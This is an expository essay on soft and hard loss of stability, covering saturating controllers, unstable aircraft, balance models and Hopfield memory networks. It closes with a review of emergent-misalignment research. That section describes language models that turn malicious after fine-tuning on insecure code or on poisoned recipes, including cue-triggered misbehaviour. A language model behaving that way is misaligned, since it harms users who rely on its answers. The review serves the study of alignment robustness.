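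With the longest records, the test gives the answer while there is still plenty of margin, since escape is practically impossible at m = 1. But if one unit of time is a day, 50,000 units are 137 years, and conditions have to stay nearly constant throughout. Closer to the boundary a shorter record is enough, because the state strays further and the cubic term affects it more, but these excursions can also carry it out of the basin. The test also used only subcritical records in which the system had not yet escaped. At m = 0.35, where the formula gives a mean wait of about 2,900 units, hardly any system would stay in the basin long enough to produce a record of 50,000.

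Measuring many places at once reduces the observation time needed to tell the two kinds of bifurcation apart. In a model of a spatial pattern, Sanders and colleagues did this with much shorter records by observing the whole field. Near the boundary, however, an escape from the target state could begin anywhere in the field, and some of the spatial systems escaped earlier than the single-variable ones.

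Very short records bias the estimates of s toward a soft loss. With only 10 units of data, the estimates were strongly negative for both kinds of bifurcation, so anyone relying on the sign would have wrongly expected a soft loss in the subcritical case.

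## Why some corrective systems fail hard

A hard loss is accompanied by a restoring force that weakens with distance from the target. Many corrective systems have such a force because the correction they can apply is limited, for example by a motor's maximum torque or a muscle's maximum strength. Beyond some deviation the correction stops growing, while the disturbance it opposes may keep growing.

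Take a process that runs away from its target at a rate equal to its deviation, with a controller that pushes it back:

dx/dt = x − k·tanh(x)

The function tanh(x) is close to x for small x and levels off at 1 for large x. The controller's push is therefore about kx near the target and never exceeds k. The slope at the target is 1 − k, so the target is stable while k is above 1, and μ equals 1 − k. Since tanh(x) is x − x³/3 plus smaller terms, the equation near the target is

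dx/dt = (1 − k)x + (k/3)x³ − …

The cubic coefficient is positive, so if the controller slowly weakens, the system loses its target in a subcritical pitchfork when k falls to 1, which is a hard loss. The basin shrinks as k approaches 1. Its edge lies where x = k·tanh(x), which gives 1.92 for k = 2, 0.55 for k = 1.1 and 0.17 for k = 1.01. Beyond the edge, the process pushes x away from the target faster than the controller can pull it back, and x grows without limit.

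In this example k sets both the gain (the response to a small deviation) and the maximum force. The equation dx/dt = x − tanh(kx) separates them by limiting the force to 1, so k sets only the gain. The edge of the basin is at 0.50 for k = 1.1, at 0.96 for k = 2 and almost exactly at 1 for k = 10. More gain cannot move the edge past 1, because there the process pushes outwards as hard as the controller can push back. Doubling the maximum force would double all these distances, but the basin would still shrink to nothing as k fell to 1.

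### When the disturbing force levels off first

Now reverse the roles:

dx/dt = −x + k·tanh(x)

This process returns to its target by itself, and a force of limited strength pushes it away. The right-hand side is the negative of the earlier one, so the equilibria are in the same places and all motion is reversed. The system loses its target when k rises past 1, and the loss is soft because the cubic coefficient, −k/3, is negative. At k = 1.1 the state settles 0.55 from the target, the same distance at which the controller in the first example was overpowered.

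If both forces have limits, the lower limit decides. Let the disturbing force level off at D and the correcting force at C:

dx/dt = D·tanh(x/D) − C·tanh(kx/C)

At the boundary, k = 1, the cubic coefficient is (1/C² − 1/D²)/3. With C = 1 and D = 2, it is +1/4 and the loss is hard. Swapping the values of C and D makes it −1/4 and the loss soft. This suggests that the loss is hard if the correcting force weakens first as the deviation grows, and soft if the disturbing force weakens first.

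The rule applies only when limits set in gradually. Suppose the force is kx up to x = 1 and stays at k beyond that. In the unstable process, the edge of the basin is at x = k for every k above 1. The controller still recovers from a deviation of 1 at k = 1.01 but from none at k = 0.99, so the basin does not shrink to zero as k falls toward 1. If the process is instead stabilizing and the limited force destabilizing, the state jumps from zero to about 1 as k rises past 1, but it returns to zero at the same k.

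Grawitter, van Buel and colleagues (2018), in *Dissipative systems with nonlocal delayed feedback control*, found such a jump in simulations of a process that is stable by itself but oscillates under strong delayed feedback. When they limited the feedback force with tanh, the oscillation grew smoothly from zero. With a sharp cut-off, it started at a finite size and was largest right at the boundary.

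The rule also assumes the limits are the same in both directions. A force that levels off sooner on one side adds a quadratic term. With one variable, the loss is then hard on one side whichever force levels off, though the jump is small if the asymmetry is slight and the disturbing force is the one that levels off. For oscillations, the quadratic and cubic terms both affect whether the loss is soft or hard, as in the formula for l1. Illing and Gauthier's *Hopf bifurcations in time-delay systems with band-limited feedback* shows that the same holds for delayed feedback loops.

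### Aircraft that need their controllers

Some fighter aircraft are unstable by design, because an unstable airframe can be lighter and more manoeuvrable. Their computers have to correct the nose angle continuously. In *Respect the Unstable* (2003), based on a 1989 lecture, Gunter Stein warns that such systems are "only locally stable". His argument applies to systems with any number of variables. In a direction where the uncontrolled system is unstable, a deviation grows at a rate proportional to its size, but the controller's effect on that rate is limited. A large enough deviation therefore keeps growing whatever the controller does.

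A limit on how fast the force can change has the same effect. Suppose a control surface can turn at no more than 50 degrees per second. It can follow an oscillation of 5 degrees either way at up to 10 radians per second, but one of 10 degrees either way at only up to 5 radians per second. A large enough oscillation therefore makes the surface lag behind its commands, even if the surface never reaches its maximum angle.

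Stein illustrates this with the X-29, a research aircraft with forward-swept wings. At some subsonic speeds, a deviation of its nose would double in about 0.12 seconds without control. Stein compares flying it by hand to balancing a one-foot stick. In simulations that limited how fast the control surfaces could move, small commands produced a large overshoot that decayed. Larger commands drove the surfaces at their maximum rate, and a very slight further increase made the aircraft diverge.

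The Swedish JAS 39 Gripen was about half as unstable as the X-29. A prototype crashed on landing in February 1989, and the pilot escaped with minor injuries. According to Stein, investigators attributed the crash to unstable oscillations in which the actuators had reached their limits. Engineers redesigned the control laws, but a second Gripen crashed from similar causes in August 1993 before a further redesign succeeded.

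Engineers had limited scope for redesign because a less demanding controller reaches the rate limit later but suppresses disturbances less well. Stein's rule of thumb is that the controller should remain accurate up to a frequency ten times the rate at which the aircraft diverges. For the X-29 this ratio was less than seven, and several design teams failed to find a controller that met the usual safety margins. The aircraft flew under a special exemption and completed 374 test flights without incident.

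Stein finds the same pattern in the Chernobyl accident of 1986. At full power the reactor was stable, but at low power more steam strengthened the reaction, which in turn made more steam. Operators had brought the power down to about 6 per cent of its rated level and had withdrawn nearly all the control rods. When the steam began to build up, the automatic controller inserted its rods at full speed, which was too slow. (Stein calls this account very simplified.)

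These cases are good evidence that limits on force and speed create a basin edge, and that crossing it can be disastrous. They are weaker evidence about whether the target's own loss of stability is soft or hard, because a basin can have an outer edge even if that loss is soft. In the Gripen, a large oscillation carried the state out of the basin, and Stein does not calculate l1 for any of these systems.

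### Balancing with a delay

Standing upright is a similar task, with the muscles as actuators and a delay in the nerves. In *Saturation limits the contribution of acceleration feedback to balancing against reaction delay*, Zhang, Stepan and Insperger (2018) model a body as an upside-down pendulum that pivots at the ankle. The muscles respond to the angle of lean, its speed and its acceleration as they were a fraction of a second earlier. A tanh function limits their torque to 15 newton metres. The control parameter is the delay, and the body loses its balance in a Hopf bifurcation when the delay becomes too long.

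| Acceleration gain | Longest stable delay (seconds) | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.140 | soft |
| 0.2 | 0.168 | soft |
| 0.4 | 0.196 | hard |
| 0.6 | 0.223 | hard |
| 0.8 | 0.251 | hard |

Responding to acceleration lets the body tolerate a longer delay, but above a certain gain it makes the loss hard. The correcting force has the same limit in all five rows, so the simple rule predicts a hard loss in every row, which is wrong for the first two.

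The rule fails because a delayed correction can itself cause the oscillation. As the swings grow, the muscles deliver a smaller share of the commanded torque, as if all the gains had fallen. Without acceleration feedback, reducing every gain by a tenth in the model's linear equation raises the longest stable delay from 0.140 to 0.143 seconds. The late corrections were too strong, so weakening them steadies the body, and the torque limit keeps the oscillation small. At an acceleration gain of 0.6, the same reduction lowers the longest stable delay from 0.223 to 0.217 seconds, so the torque limit makes a growing swing worse. At a gain of 0.2, the reduction makes almost no difference, which puts this case close to a Bautin point.

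A better rule is therefore to treat the limited force as a linear one whose gain falls as the swing grows. The loss is hard if lowering the gain at the boundary would destabilise the target, and soft if lowering it would stabilise the target. The two tanh examples also fit this rule, since a lower k destabilises the first and stabilises the second.

The better rule also explains why a pendulum model with unlimited control can have a hard loss. Zhang, Stepan and Insperger (2017), in *Hopf Bifurcation in a Nonlinear Mechanical Model of Human Balancing*, found one for most realistic values of such a model, even though gravity's toppling effect grows more slowly than the angle of lean, so the disturbing force weakens before the control does. Delayed corrections are already too large, and weaker gravity makes them more oversized. For the values they use, it also shortens the longest stable delay.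 This effect is negligible in the model with limited muscles, because the torque limit contributes thousands of times more to the cubic coefficient.

Zhang and colleagues simulated the hard case at an acceleration gain of 0.6 and a delay of 0.21 seconds, where standing upright is still linearly stable. The simulated body recovered from a lean of 0.9 degrees, but from 3.4 degrees it swayed once and then fell. They compare this to a hesitation seen in some videos of elderly people falling. In their formula, the unstable cycle's size is proportional to the torque limit, so a person with half the strength can recover from only half as much sway.

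The soft cases also have a limit on how far the body can lean. In this model, the toppling torque from gravity exceeds the torque from ankle stiffness by about 129 newton metres per radian of lean, so a corrective torque of 15 newton metres can hold a lean of at most 0.12 radians, or 7 degrees. A body at rest beyond that angle falls, even if its delay is short. The small oscillation that follows a soft loss is therefore safe only while it stays well inside this limit.

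### Making a hard boundary soft without moving it

Because the cubic term decides the kind of loss and the linear term decides where it happens, an engineer can change one and leave the other alone. In the first tanh example, suppose that a second device adds a force −cx³:

dx/dt = x − k·tanh(x) − cx³

The new force has zero slope at the target, so the boundary stays at k = 1. The cubic coefficient there becomes 1/3 − c, and the loss is soft if c is greater than 1/3. With c = 1, the system at k = 1.1 returns from any deviation; without the new force, it returned only from deviations below 0.55. At k = 0.99, it settles 0.12 from the target instead of moving away without limit. A smaller c, such as 0.2, leaves the loss hard, but the state stops at about 1.3.

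Abed and Fu (1985), in *Local Feedback Stabilization and Bifurcation Control, I. Hopf Bifurcation*, developed this idea for oscillations. They showed that feedback can generically make an equilibrium attracting at the Hopf boundary itself, so that the loss is soft, and they calculated the feedback directly from a series expansion of the equations. In *Bifurcation Control and Feedback Stabilization* (1986), they gave explicit feedback laws for the case of a single zero eigenvalue, which includes the pitchfork.

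The added terms need not be cubic. *Local Bifurcation Control in a Rotor-Magnetic Bearing System* (2003) studies a shaft held by magnets and shows that certain quadratic terms in the feedback make the Hopf bifurcation supercritical. A suitable feedback does not always exist, however. *Feedback Stabilization of Steady-State and Hopf Bifurcations* (Wang and Murray, 1998) studies systems in which the controller has no linear influence on the failing motion, and derives conditions under which no sufficiently smooth feedback can make the loss soft.

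A designer can also change the object itself. He, Howell and colleagues (2025), in *Adjoint-based Hopf-bifurcation Instability Suppression via First Lyapunov Coefficient*, let an optimization program adjust a design while keeping l1 below a chosen negative value. This requires the derivative of l1 with respect to each design variable. Changing one variable at a time to estimate these derivatives would be slow for a wing with thousands of variables. The adjoint method computes them all together by solving a few extra linear equations, and the amount of computation hardly depends on the number of variables.

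One of their tests concerns flutter, an oscillation in which a wing draws energy from the air flowing past it. The model is a section of wing on springs, and it lost stability hard at first. The twisting spring had a cubic coefficient of −3, so its resistance weakened as the wing began to twist. The program raised the coefficient to +1 in four steps, which made the loss soft, as adding −cx³ does. The flutter speed did not change because it depends only on the linear part of the spring.

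Changing the kind of boundary can have drawbacks. In a simpler test, the program could make the loss soft only by moving the boundary from a parameter value of about 1.0 to 0.73. He and colleagues also warn that a design with a negative l1 can still have a dangerous large oscillation. Their method follows a single mode of oscillation, and a design change may cause a different mode to lose stability first.

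### Whether the force is available

One objection to adding −cx³ is that it assumes a force the system lacks. The controller failed because its force was limited, and a cubic term requires the most force when the deviation is large. A second device with unlimited strength would solve the problem, but it would have made the first device unnecessary.

The objection is only partly right, as the equation for a single actuator with a greatest force of 1 shows. If it has to supply both terms, then

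dx/dt = x − tanh(kx + cx³)

At k = 1 the cubic coefficient is still 1/3 − c, so c above 1/3 makes the loss soft. This is possible because the original controller did not use all of the actuator's force. With k = 1.1 and no cubic term, the edge of the basin was at 0.50, where the actuator was using only half of its strength. With c = 1 the actuator responds more strongly at that distance, and the edge moves out to 0.96. The edge is still at 0.95 when k reaches 1, where there was no basin left without the cubic term.

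No choice of c can move the edge past 1, and a steady load lowers this limit. A constant outward push of 0.4 uses up part of the force and lowers it to 0.6. The soft loss also leads to a hard one later. With c = 1, the state drifts away from zero as k falls below 1, and it reaches 0.78 when k is 0.73. There it meets the edge of its basin in a fold and runs away. The added feedback thus produces a visible drift before the sudden failure, which gives an operator who is watching time to act.

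A real system's spare force depends on its other tasks. Skogestad, Havre and Larsson (2002), in *Control Limitations for Unstable Plants*, show that stabilising an unstable process requires a minimum amount of control effort. Measurement noise and disturbances can raise this minimum above what the actuator can supply, which may make stabilisation impossible. A cubic term also requires faster changes of force at large deviations, so an actuator like the Gripen's may reach its rate limit sooner.

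Some remedies make better use of the available force instead of adding more. Many controllers keep a running sum of past errors, which can build up while the actuator is at its limit. Engineers commonly add "anti-windup" logic to prevent this. Glattfelder and Schaufelberger, in *Antiwindup and Override Control for Exponentially Unstable Systems with Actuator Constraints*, show that the standard form of this logic does not enlarge the small basin of an unstable process whose actuator is limited in both force and rate. They propose an override that does.

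Kapasouris, Athans and Stein (1988), in *Design of Feedback Control Systems for Unstable Plants with Saturating Actuators*, instead put a filter between the operator and the controller. The filter changes a command only when it is large enough to saturate the actuators. This protects an aircraft from its pilot's large commands but not from gusts of wind, so the designer still has to check that the worst expected gust leaves the aircraft inside its basin of attraction.

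## Loss of stored patterns in memory networks

A Hopfield network is a model of memory whose target states come from the data it stores. *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) describes a network of N simple units with a connection between every pair. Each unit is in state +1 or −1 (Hopfield wrote 1 and 0), and a pattern is a list of states, ξ1 to ξN, one for each unit. When the network starts from a damaged copy of a stored pattern, it corrects the wrong units one at a time until it reaches the pattern or a state very close to it.

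Training follows the Hebbian rule, which strengthens the connection between two units for every pattern in which they agree and weakens it for every pattern in which they differ. The connection between units i and j is therefore

Jij = (1/N) × (the sum of ξiξj over all stored patterns)

Each unit adds up the states of the others, weighted by these connections, and takes the sign of the total, hi. The network's energy is −½ times the sum of Jijsisj over all i and j, where si is the state of unit i. Because connections are the same in both directions, the energy falls by 2|hi| whenever a unit changes state, so the network must eventually stop changing.

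Hopfield measured the basins of attraction in a network of 30 units storing 5 patterns. If the starting state differed from the nearest pattern in at most 5 units, the network reached that pattern in more than 90 per cent of trials. If it differed in 12 units, the network reached the pattern in about 20 per cent.

The overlap m between the network's state and a pattern is the average of ξisi over all units. It is 1 for a perfect match, about 0 for an unrelated state and −1 for the mirror image, in which every unit is reversed. The share of wrong units is (1 − m)/2.

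### A few patterns and rising noise

Suppose that the units make random errors, so that a unit with input h takes the state +1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2h/T)). T is the noise level, and the unit's average state is tanh(h/T). If the network stores one pattern, the input to unit i is ξim, so its average state is ξi·tanh(m/T). Multiplying by ξi and averaging over all units gives

m = tanh(m/T)

A few more random patterns make no difference in a large network, because their overlaps with the first are only about 1/√N.

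*Stochastic Thermodynamics of Associative Memory* (Rooke, Krotov and colleagues, 2026) derives the equation of motion for networks that store far fewer patterns than they could. In suitable units, the equation is dm/dt = −m + tanh(m/T). Substituting x = m/T gives dx/dt = −x + k·tanh(x) with k = 1/T, which describes the process that returns to zero by itself while a limited force pushes it away.

Above T = 1, the only solution is zero overlap (m = 0). Below T = 1, the pattern and its mirror image are both stable, with an overlap of 0.96 at T = 0.5, 0.53 at T = 0.9 and 0.17 at T = 0.99. Just below T = 1, the overlap is about √(3(1 − T)), so it shrinks continuously to zero as T rises to 1. This is a supercritical pitchfork bifurcation traversed backwards, so the loss is soft.

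A user who can tolerate errors in 5 per cent of units needs an overlap of at least 0.9, so the memory has already failed for that user at T = 0.61.

Lowering T again restores the size of the overlap, but the network may not return to the same pattern. A network that stores p patterns can settle from m = 0 into any of them or their mirror images, so there are 2p possible outcomes. The connections still store every pattern, but the state no longer shows which one the network had retrieved.

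### Too many patterns

Stored patterns can also interfere with each other. With 100 units and no noise, Hopfield found that 5 stored patterns were almost always stable. When 15 were stored, about half led to a stable state with fewer than 5 errors, and the rest led to states quite unlike the original pattern.

Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, calculated what happens in a very large network with αN random patterns. Each unit's input now has two parts: a signal of size m from the pattern being retrieved, and interference from the others, which behaves like a random number with variance αr. Without noise, the equations are

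- m = erf(m/√(2αr))
- r = 1/(1 − C)²
- C = √(2/(παr))·e^(−m²/(2αr))

The function erf rises from zero and levels off at 1, much like tanh. C measures how readily the units respond to a small extra input, and r measures how much that response amplifies the interference. The middle column below shows the overlaps found by solving the equations, and the last column shows the overlaps with r set to 1, which removes the amplification.

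| Patterns per unit (α) | Overlap | Overlap without amplification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.10 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| 0.138 | 0.967 | 0.992 |
| 0.15 | no retrieval | 0.989 |
| 0.30 | no retrieval | 0.90 |
| 0.60 | no retrieval | 0.33 |

At about 0.138 patterns per unit, the stable solution disappears in a fold bifurcation. Just before this happens, fewer than 2 per cent of the units are wrong, so the loss is hard and the falling accuracy gives little warning. Ota and Taki (2026), in *Phases in a class of associative memories via hidden neurons*, obtain the same threshold and note that correcting for a simplifying assumption in the method raises it to about 0.144.

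The amplification makes the loss hard. A unit usually goes wrong because other patterns pushed it. Its new state agrees better with those patterns, which strengthens their push on every other unit. At α = 0.138, this raises the standard deviation of the interference from 0.37 to 0.45 and the share of wrong units from 0.4 to 1.6 per cent. Without the amplification, the overlap would shrink continuously to zero at α = 2/π, or about 0.64. Sumedha and Singh (2026), in *Free energy landscape of Dense Associative Memory*, find this soft loss for the Hopfield network because their calculation leaves out the amplification. The omission therefore changes both the kind of boundary and its position, as ignoring many small stable variables can.

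Beyond the boundary, the network settles into a state that has no large overlap with any pattern. Such states are stable at every load, so deleting some patterns does not bring the lost memory back unless the network also gets a fresh cue. Hopfield also suggested preventing the overload by limiting each connection to whole-number values between −3 and 3, in units of one pattern's contribution. Old patterns then fade as new ones are stored, so the network keeps only recent memories.

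The same trained network can thus lose its stored patterns gradually (a soft loss) as noise increases, but suddenly (a hard loss) as the number of patterns increases. Someone who had tested it only with noise would have no reason to expect the sudden failure from overload.

The loss of retrieval under rising noise is strictly soft only when the number of patterns stays fixed while the network grows. Expanding the equations of Amit and colleagues near T = 1 shows that, for a small load α above zero, retrieval ends at about T = 1 − 1.95√α, where the overlap jumps from about 1.9α^(1/4). For 100 patterns in a million units, retrieval ends at T = 0.98 with an overlap of 0.19. At low loads the jump may be too small to matter.

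This is also a very simple kind of training. The Hebbian rule adds up patterns without correcting errors, and the connections are symmetric, which rules out sustained oscillations when there is no noise. Other trained networks need not have either property, so the result shows what can happen but may not hold for them.

### Soft and hard loss as phase transitions

Physicists call the loss at T = 1 a continuous, or second-order, phase transition because m reaches zero without a jump. A transition with a jump is first-order. In the simplest models, the network changes in whatever direction lowers its free energy, which combines energy with the number of arrangements that share the same overlap. A continuous transition then corresponds to a soft loss and a first-order transition to a hard one, but the correspondence has limits.

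A first-order transition happens where two valleys are equally deep. The hard loss usually happens at a different parameter value, where the valley the system occupies disappears. Physicists call this point a spinodal. In the Hopfield network without noise, the valleys of the stored patterns stop being the deepest at α = 0.051 but exist up to 0.138. Between these values retrieval is metastable, meaning it lasts even though a deeper valley exists.

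How long a metastable state lasts depends on how the parts of the system interact. In water cooled below its freezing point, a small crystal can form in one place and spread, a process called nucleation. The energy barrier to forming the crystal does not depend on the amount of water, so a large sample usually freezes long before the liquid state becomes unstable. In a Hopfield network every unit interacts with every other, so no region can change state on its own. Amit and colleagues find energy barriers proportional to the number of units, N, which keep a large network in a metastable state for an extremely long time.

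Sharp boundaries exist only in the limit of infinitely many units. For one pattern at T = 0.9, the barrier between the pattern and its mirror image, divided by T, is 0.00816N, where N is the number of units. The waiting time for a jump between them is roughly proportional to e^(0.00816N), which is about 2 for 100 units, 3,500 for 1,000 and 10³⁵ for 10,000. A small network can therefore jump to the mirror image well before T reaches 1, even though the loss in a large network would be soft.

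Overload also looks less sharp in simulations than in the theory. *Statistical mechanics of neural networks near saturation* (1987), the longer account by the same three physicists, reports that the overlap did not fall to zero above the threshold, although there were too many errors for useful retrieval.

### Networks that store more patterns

Dense associative memories store more patterns by making the energy depend on a higher power of the overlap, k, where the Hopfield network has k = 2. For k = 4 and one pattern, the equation of motion becomes

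dm/dt = −m + tanh(m³/T)

The signal is now proportional to m³, which is negligible near m = 0. The slope there is therefore −1 at every noise level above zero, so the state without a memory is stable and there is no pitchfork bifurcation. Retrieval can end only in a fold. Ota and Taki place the fold at T = 0.496, where the equation gives an overlap of 0.89.

Rooke and colleagues find that this ever-present attractor can make retrieval fail in a way that does not occur in the ordinary Hopfield network. At low noise, its basin extends to an overlap of about √T. The basin shrinks as the noise falls but never disappears, so a very large network that has lost its pattern does not recover it when the noise is lowered again. Rooke and colleagues also find that networks with higher k make fewer retrieval errors but tolerate less damage to the cue.

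Storage capacity is the reason to accept these drawbacks. Ota and Taki calculate that a network of N units with k = 4 can store up to 0.0132N³ patterns without noise. For 1,000 units, this is about 13 million patterns, compared with 138 for the Hopfield network. Overload again causes a hard loss, at an overlap of 0.92.

Changing k is not the only way to turn the soft boundary into a hard one. Aguilera, Morales and colleagues (2024), in *Explosive neural networks via higher-order interactions in curved statistical manifolds*, add a parameter γ that makes the effective noise depend on the overlap. With one pattern, their equation is

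dm/dt = −m + tanh(m/(T(1 + γm²/2)))

If γ is negative, a larger overlap lowers the effective noise, which increases the overlap further. At T = 1 the cubic coefficient is −(1/3 + γ/2), so the loss should change from soft to hard as γ falls below −2/3. Aguilera and colleagues find a continuous loss at γ = −0.5 and a jump with hysteresis at γ = −1.5. In the equation, the memory at γ = −1.5 persists up to T = 1.61, where the overlap drops from 0.95 to zero, and retrieval returns only when T falls below 1. The network with the hard boundary therefore keeps its memory at higher noise than the one with the soft boundary, which loses it at T = 1.

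Other recent models store a number of patterns that grows exponentially with N. One version retrieves them by the same calculation as softmax attention, which is used in the transformer networks of language models. *Geometric Entropy and Retrieval Phase Transitions in Continuous Dense Associative Memory* (Petrova, Polyachenko and State, 2026) calculates how noise ends retrieval when all patterns have the same length. For e^(0.1N) patterns and a rule that strongly favours the closest match, its formulas give a transition at T = 0.75, with an overlap of 0.69 just before it.

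This is a first-order transition in the physicists' sense, since the calculation compares the free energy of retrieval with that of the competing states. The calculation does not determine where retrieval becomes unstable. Ota and Taki study a similar network whose patterns vary in length, and find that the state retrieving a typical pattern never has the lowest free energy. That state is still metastable over a wide range of noise and load, and the time to escape it grows exponentially with N.

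Petrova and colleagues tested their theory in simulations with 148 patterns and either 50 or 100 units. The overlap fell sharply near the predicted noise level. However, noise can quickly push networks this small across the barriers, so the simulations do not show how long a much larger network would keep retrieving its patterns beyond the transition.

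## Evidence on language models and learning agents

The equations of a Hopfield network determine whether its loss of stability is soft or hard. Nobody has such equations for the behaviour of a large language model, so researchers vary some condition and measure how much the behaviour changes. Their results help determine whether a loss of stability is soft or hard only if one can identify the state, the control parameter and the distance from the target.

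A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Developers first train it on general text, then train it to act as a helpful and harmless assistant. They or their customers may also fine-tune it, or train it further on a small set of examples. The target state is the behaviour the developers intended, and a model that departs from it is misaligned.

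| What the experimenter varies | State | Role of the varied quantity | Usual measure of distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of harmful training data | weights | control parameter | rate of misaligned answers |
| Number of training steps | weights | time | rate of misaligned answers |
| Size of a weight change | weights | disturbance of the state | rate of harmful answers |
| Strength of an added internal signal | text so far | control parameter | rate of misaligned answers |
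| Length of a task | text so far and surroundings | time | share of actions that serve another goal |

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) notes that research on neural networks has borrowed the language of phase transitions from physics, sometimes with training time in place of temperature. This can mislead, because an experimenter can hold temperature constant but not training time. A sudden change over time can also follow a soft loss. For example, when system A starts from a deviation of one millionth at μ = 0.01, it stays below a tenth of its final radius for 921 units of time, then grows to nine tenths of it in another 302.

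Huang, Chen and Dong derive a similar effect for language models in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026). If p is the probability that an answer is aligned, their formula for the effect of a small training step contains the factor p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.0099 when p is 0.99. The same training signal therefore moves a half-aligned model about 25 times faster than a nearly aligned one, and under a steady signal the model changes slowly at first and then rapidly.

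### Telling the two kinds apart

At a hard boundary, the system's distance from the target jumps instead of growing from zero, and the system usually returns to the target at a different parameter value from the one at which it left. Near such a boundary, repeated runs under the same conditions can fall into two clusters.

To test whether a language model loses alignment softly or hard, an experimenter could fine-tune an aligned model on mixtures with 5, 10, 15 per cent of harmful data and so on, with several runs for each mixture, until the scores stop changing. The experimenter would then train a misaligned model on the same mixtures. After a soft loss, both series should end at the same scores. After a hard loss with hysteresis, some mixtures would leave the first model aligned and the second misaligned. None of the studies below includes all of these steps.

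The clusters have to be clusters of training runs. If one model gives malicious answers 20 per cent of the time, its answers may divide clearly into good and bad, but that does not show that its weights have two stable states.

A steep curve is weak evidence because many scores have a threshold built in. In *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026), for example, another language model grades each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Suppose that all answers are coherent and that their alignment scores scatter around a mean with a standard deviation of 10. A steady decline in the mean would then look like a sudden collapse. As the mean falls from 100 to 60, the rate of misaligned answers rises only to 0.1 per cent, but it reaches 2 per cent at a mean of 50, 16 per cent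 at 40, 50 per cent at 30 and 84 per cent at 20.

Sampling also hides small changes. Rao and colleagues sample 50 answers to each of eight questions. Even if all 400 answers are acceptable, the true rate of misaligned answers could be as high as 0.7 per cent.

The softmax, which turns a model's internal scores for tokens into probabilities, can also produce apparent jumps. In *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Prakash and Dontabhaktuni (2026) trained five models on ten sentences in which the correct word had a close rival, such as "shame" and "guilt". Their measure of the model's preference for the correct word made sharp jumps that resembled phase transitions. The jumps persisted when the model's representations of words were frozen, so Prakash and Dontabhaktuni traced them to the softmax rather than to a sudden reorganisation of those representations. If the score of one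 word relative to its only rival rises steadily from −4 to +4, its probability rises from 2 to 98 per cent, and nearly half of that rise happens in the middle quarter of the score's range.

### Varying the share of harmful data

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), the effect did not appear in models trained on secure code, or on insecure code presented as teaching material.

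Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, varied the share of bad examples in sets of 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared at 25 per cent for subtly wrong health advice but not until 75 per cent for insecure code. They also used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the model's internal activity into many separate features. One feature, active on the speech of morally questionable characters, became noticeably more active at 5 per cent bad data, when the misalignment score was still zero.

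The early internal change would fit a soft loss that the score was too coarse to detect. It would also fit a hard loss, because a target can drift before it disappears in a fold. Telling the two apart would require the scores of many individual runs at closely spaced mixtures.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) shows that the measured boundary can depend on the test questions. Its training sets contained 10, 20 or 30 per cent fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were ordinary recipes without fish. The models gave no misaligned answers to general questions with any of these mixtures, but they did give them to questions with a cue related to fish or the sea, and more often as the share of poisonous recipes grew. A tester who used only general questions would place the boundary above 30 per cent, although the behaviour had already changed. The gradual rise on cued questions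 favours a soft loss, but three mixtures are too few to rule out a small jump below 10 per cent.

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, trained GPT-4o on sets with 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent correct answers in four fields, with three runs for each combination. In finance, health and law, they report noticeable moral misalignment only when more than 75 per cent of the data was wrong, and in coding they report none at any mixture. But elsewhere in the paper, they write that 10 to 25 per cent wrong data increased dangerous and misaligned answers tenfold. Because these claims conflict and the mixtures are so widely spaced, the study does not support one kind of bifurcation over the other.

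The control parameter also includes more than the share of bad data. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) finds that a fixed amount of bad data does more damage when it is spread over more topics. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), training on insecure code made a model with 32 billion weights broadly misaligned under LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them, but not under full fine-tuning. Distance from the target also has more than one dimension, since *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) finds that models with the same overall misalignment rate can misbehave in different ways.

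### Transitions during training

In 2025, Turner and colleagues, and separately Arnold and Lörch, studied transitions during fine-tuning. According to Rao and colleagues, Turner and colleagues reduced the trained part of the model to a single direction and found a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned regimes, along with an abrupt turn of that direction. Rao and colleagues repeated the measurement while switching between harmful and harmless data. They saw a turn at about step 200 but not in the later phases, and the turns did not consistently match changes in behaviour. Both studies followed the model over time under given data, so even a reliable turn would not show which kind of boundary the data had crossed.

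Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared misalignment with the training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training examples. In most cases misalignment increased gradually as the loss fell. They then tried to steer training towards a better-behaved solution by making the learning rate fall, restart or cycle, and looked for runs that fitted the harmful data better than others but also behaved better elsewhere. The largest such difference shrank as they sampled more answers, so they found no sign of a separate, safer solution.

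These runs used only harmful data, which put them well past any boundary. In the model with the Bautin point, two stable states coexist only below the boundary, even when the loss is hard, so the lack of a second stable state in these runs is weak evidence for a soft loss. The same search would be more informative with a data mixture just below the threshold.

### How much training undoes the change

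Misalignment can be reversed quickly. Wang and colleagues misaligned a GPT-4o model by training it on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then trained it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, its misalignment score was 0.1 per cent. When they used correct health advice instead, the score fell to 0.5 per cent, although on a broader set of tests some behaviours had not fully returned to normal after 180 steps.

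This does not rule out hysteresis, because going from purely harmful to purely harmless data is a large change of the control parameter, and a large enough change can reverse a hard loss too. In the sweep at b = 1, the system returned to the target state once μ fell below −0.25. The missing experiment is to train the misaligned model on a mixture that would leave an aligned model aligned, such as 10 per cent insecure code, and see whether it recovers.

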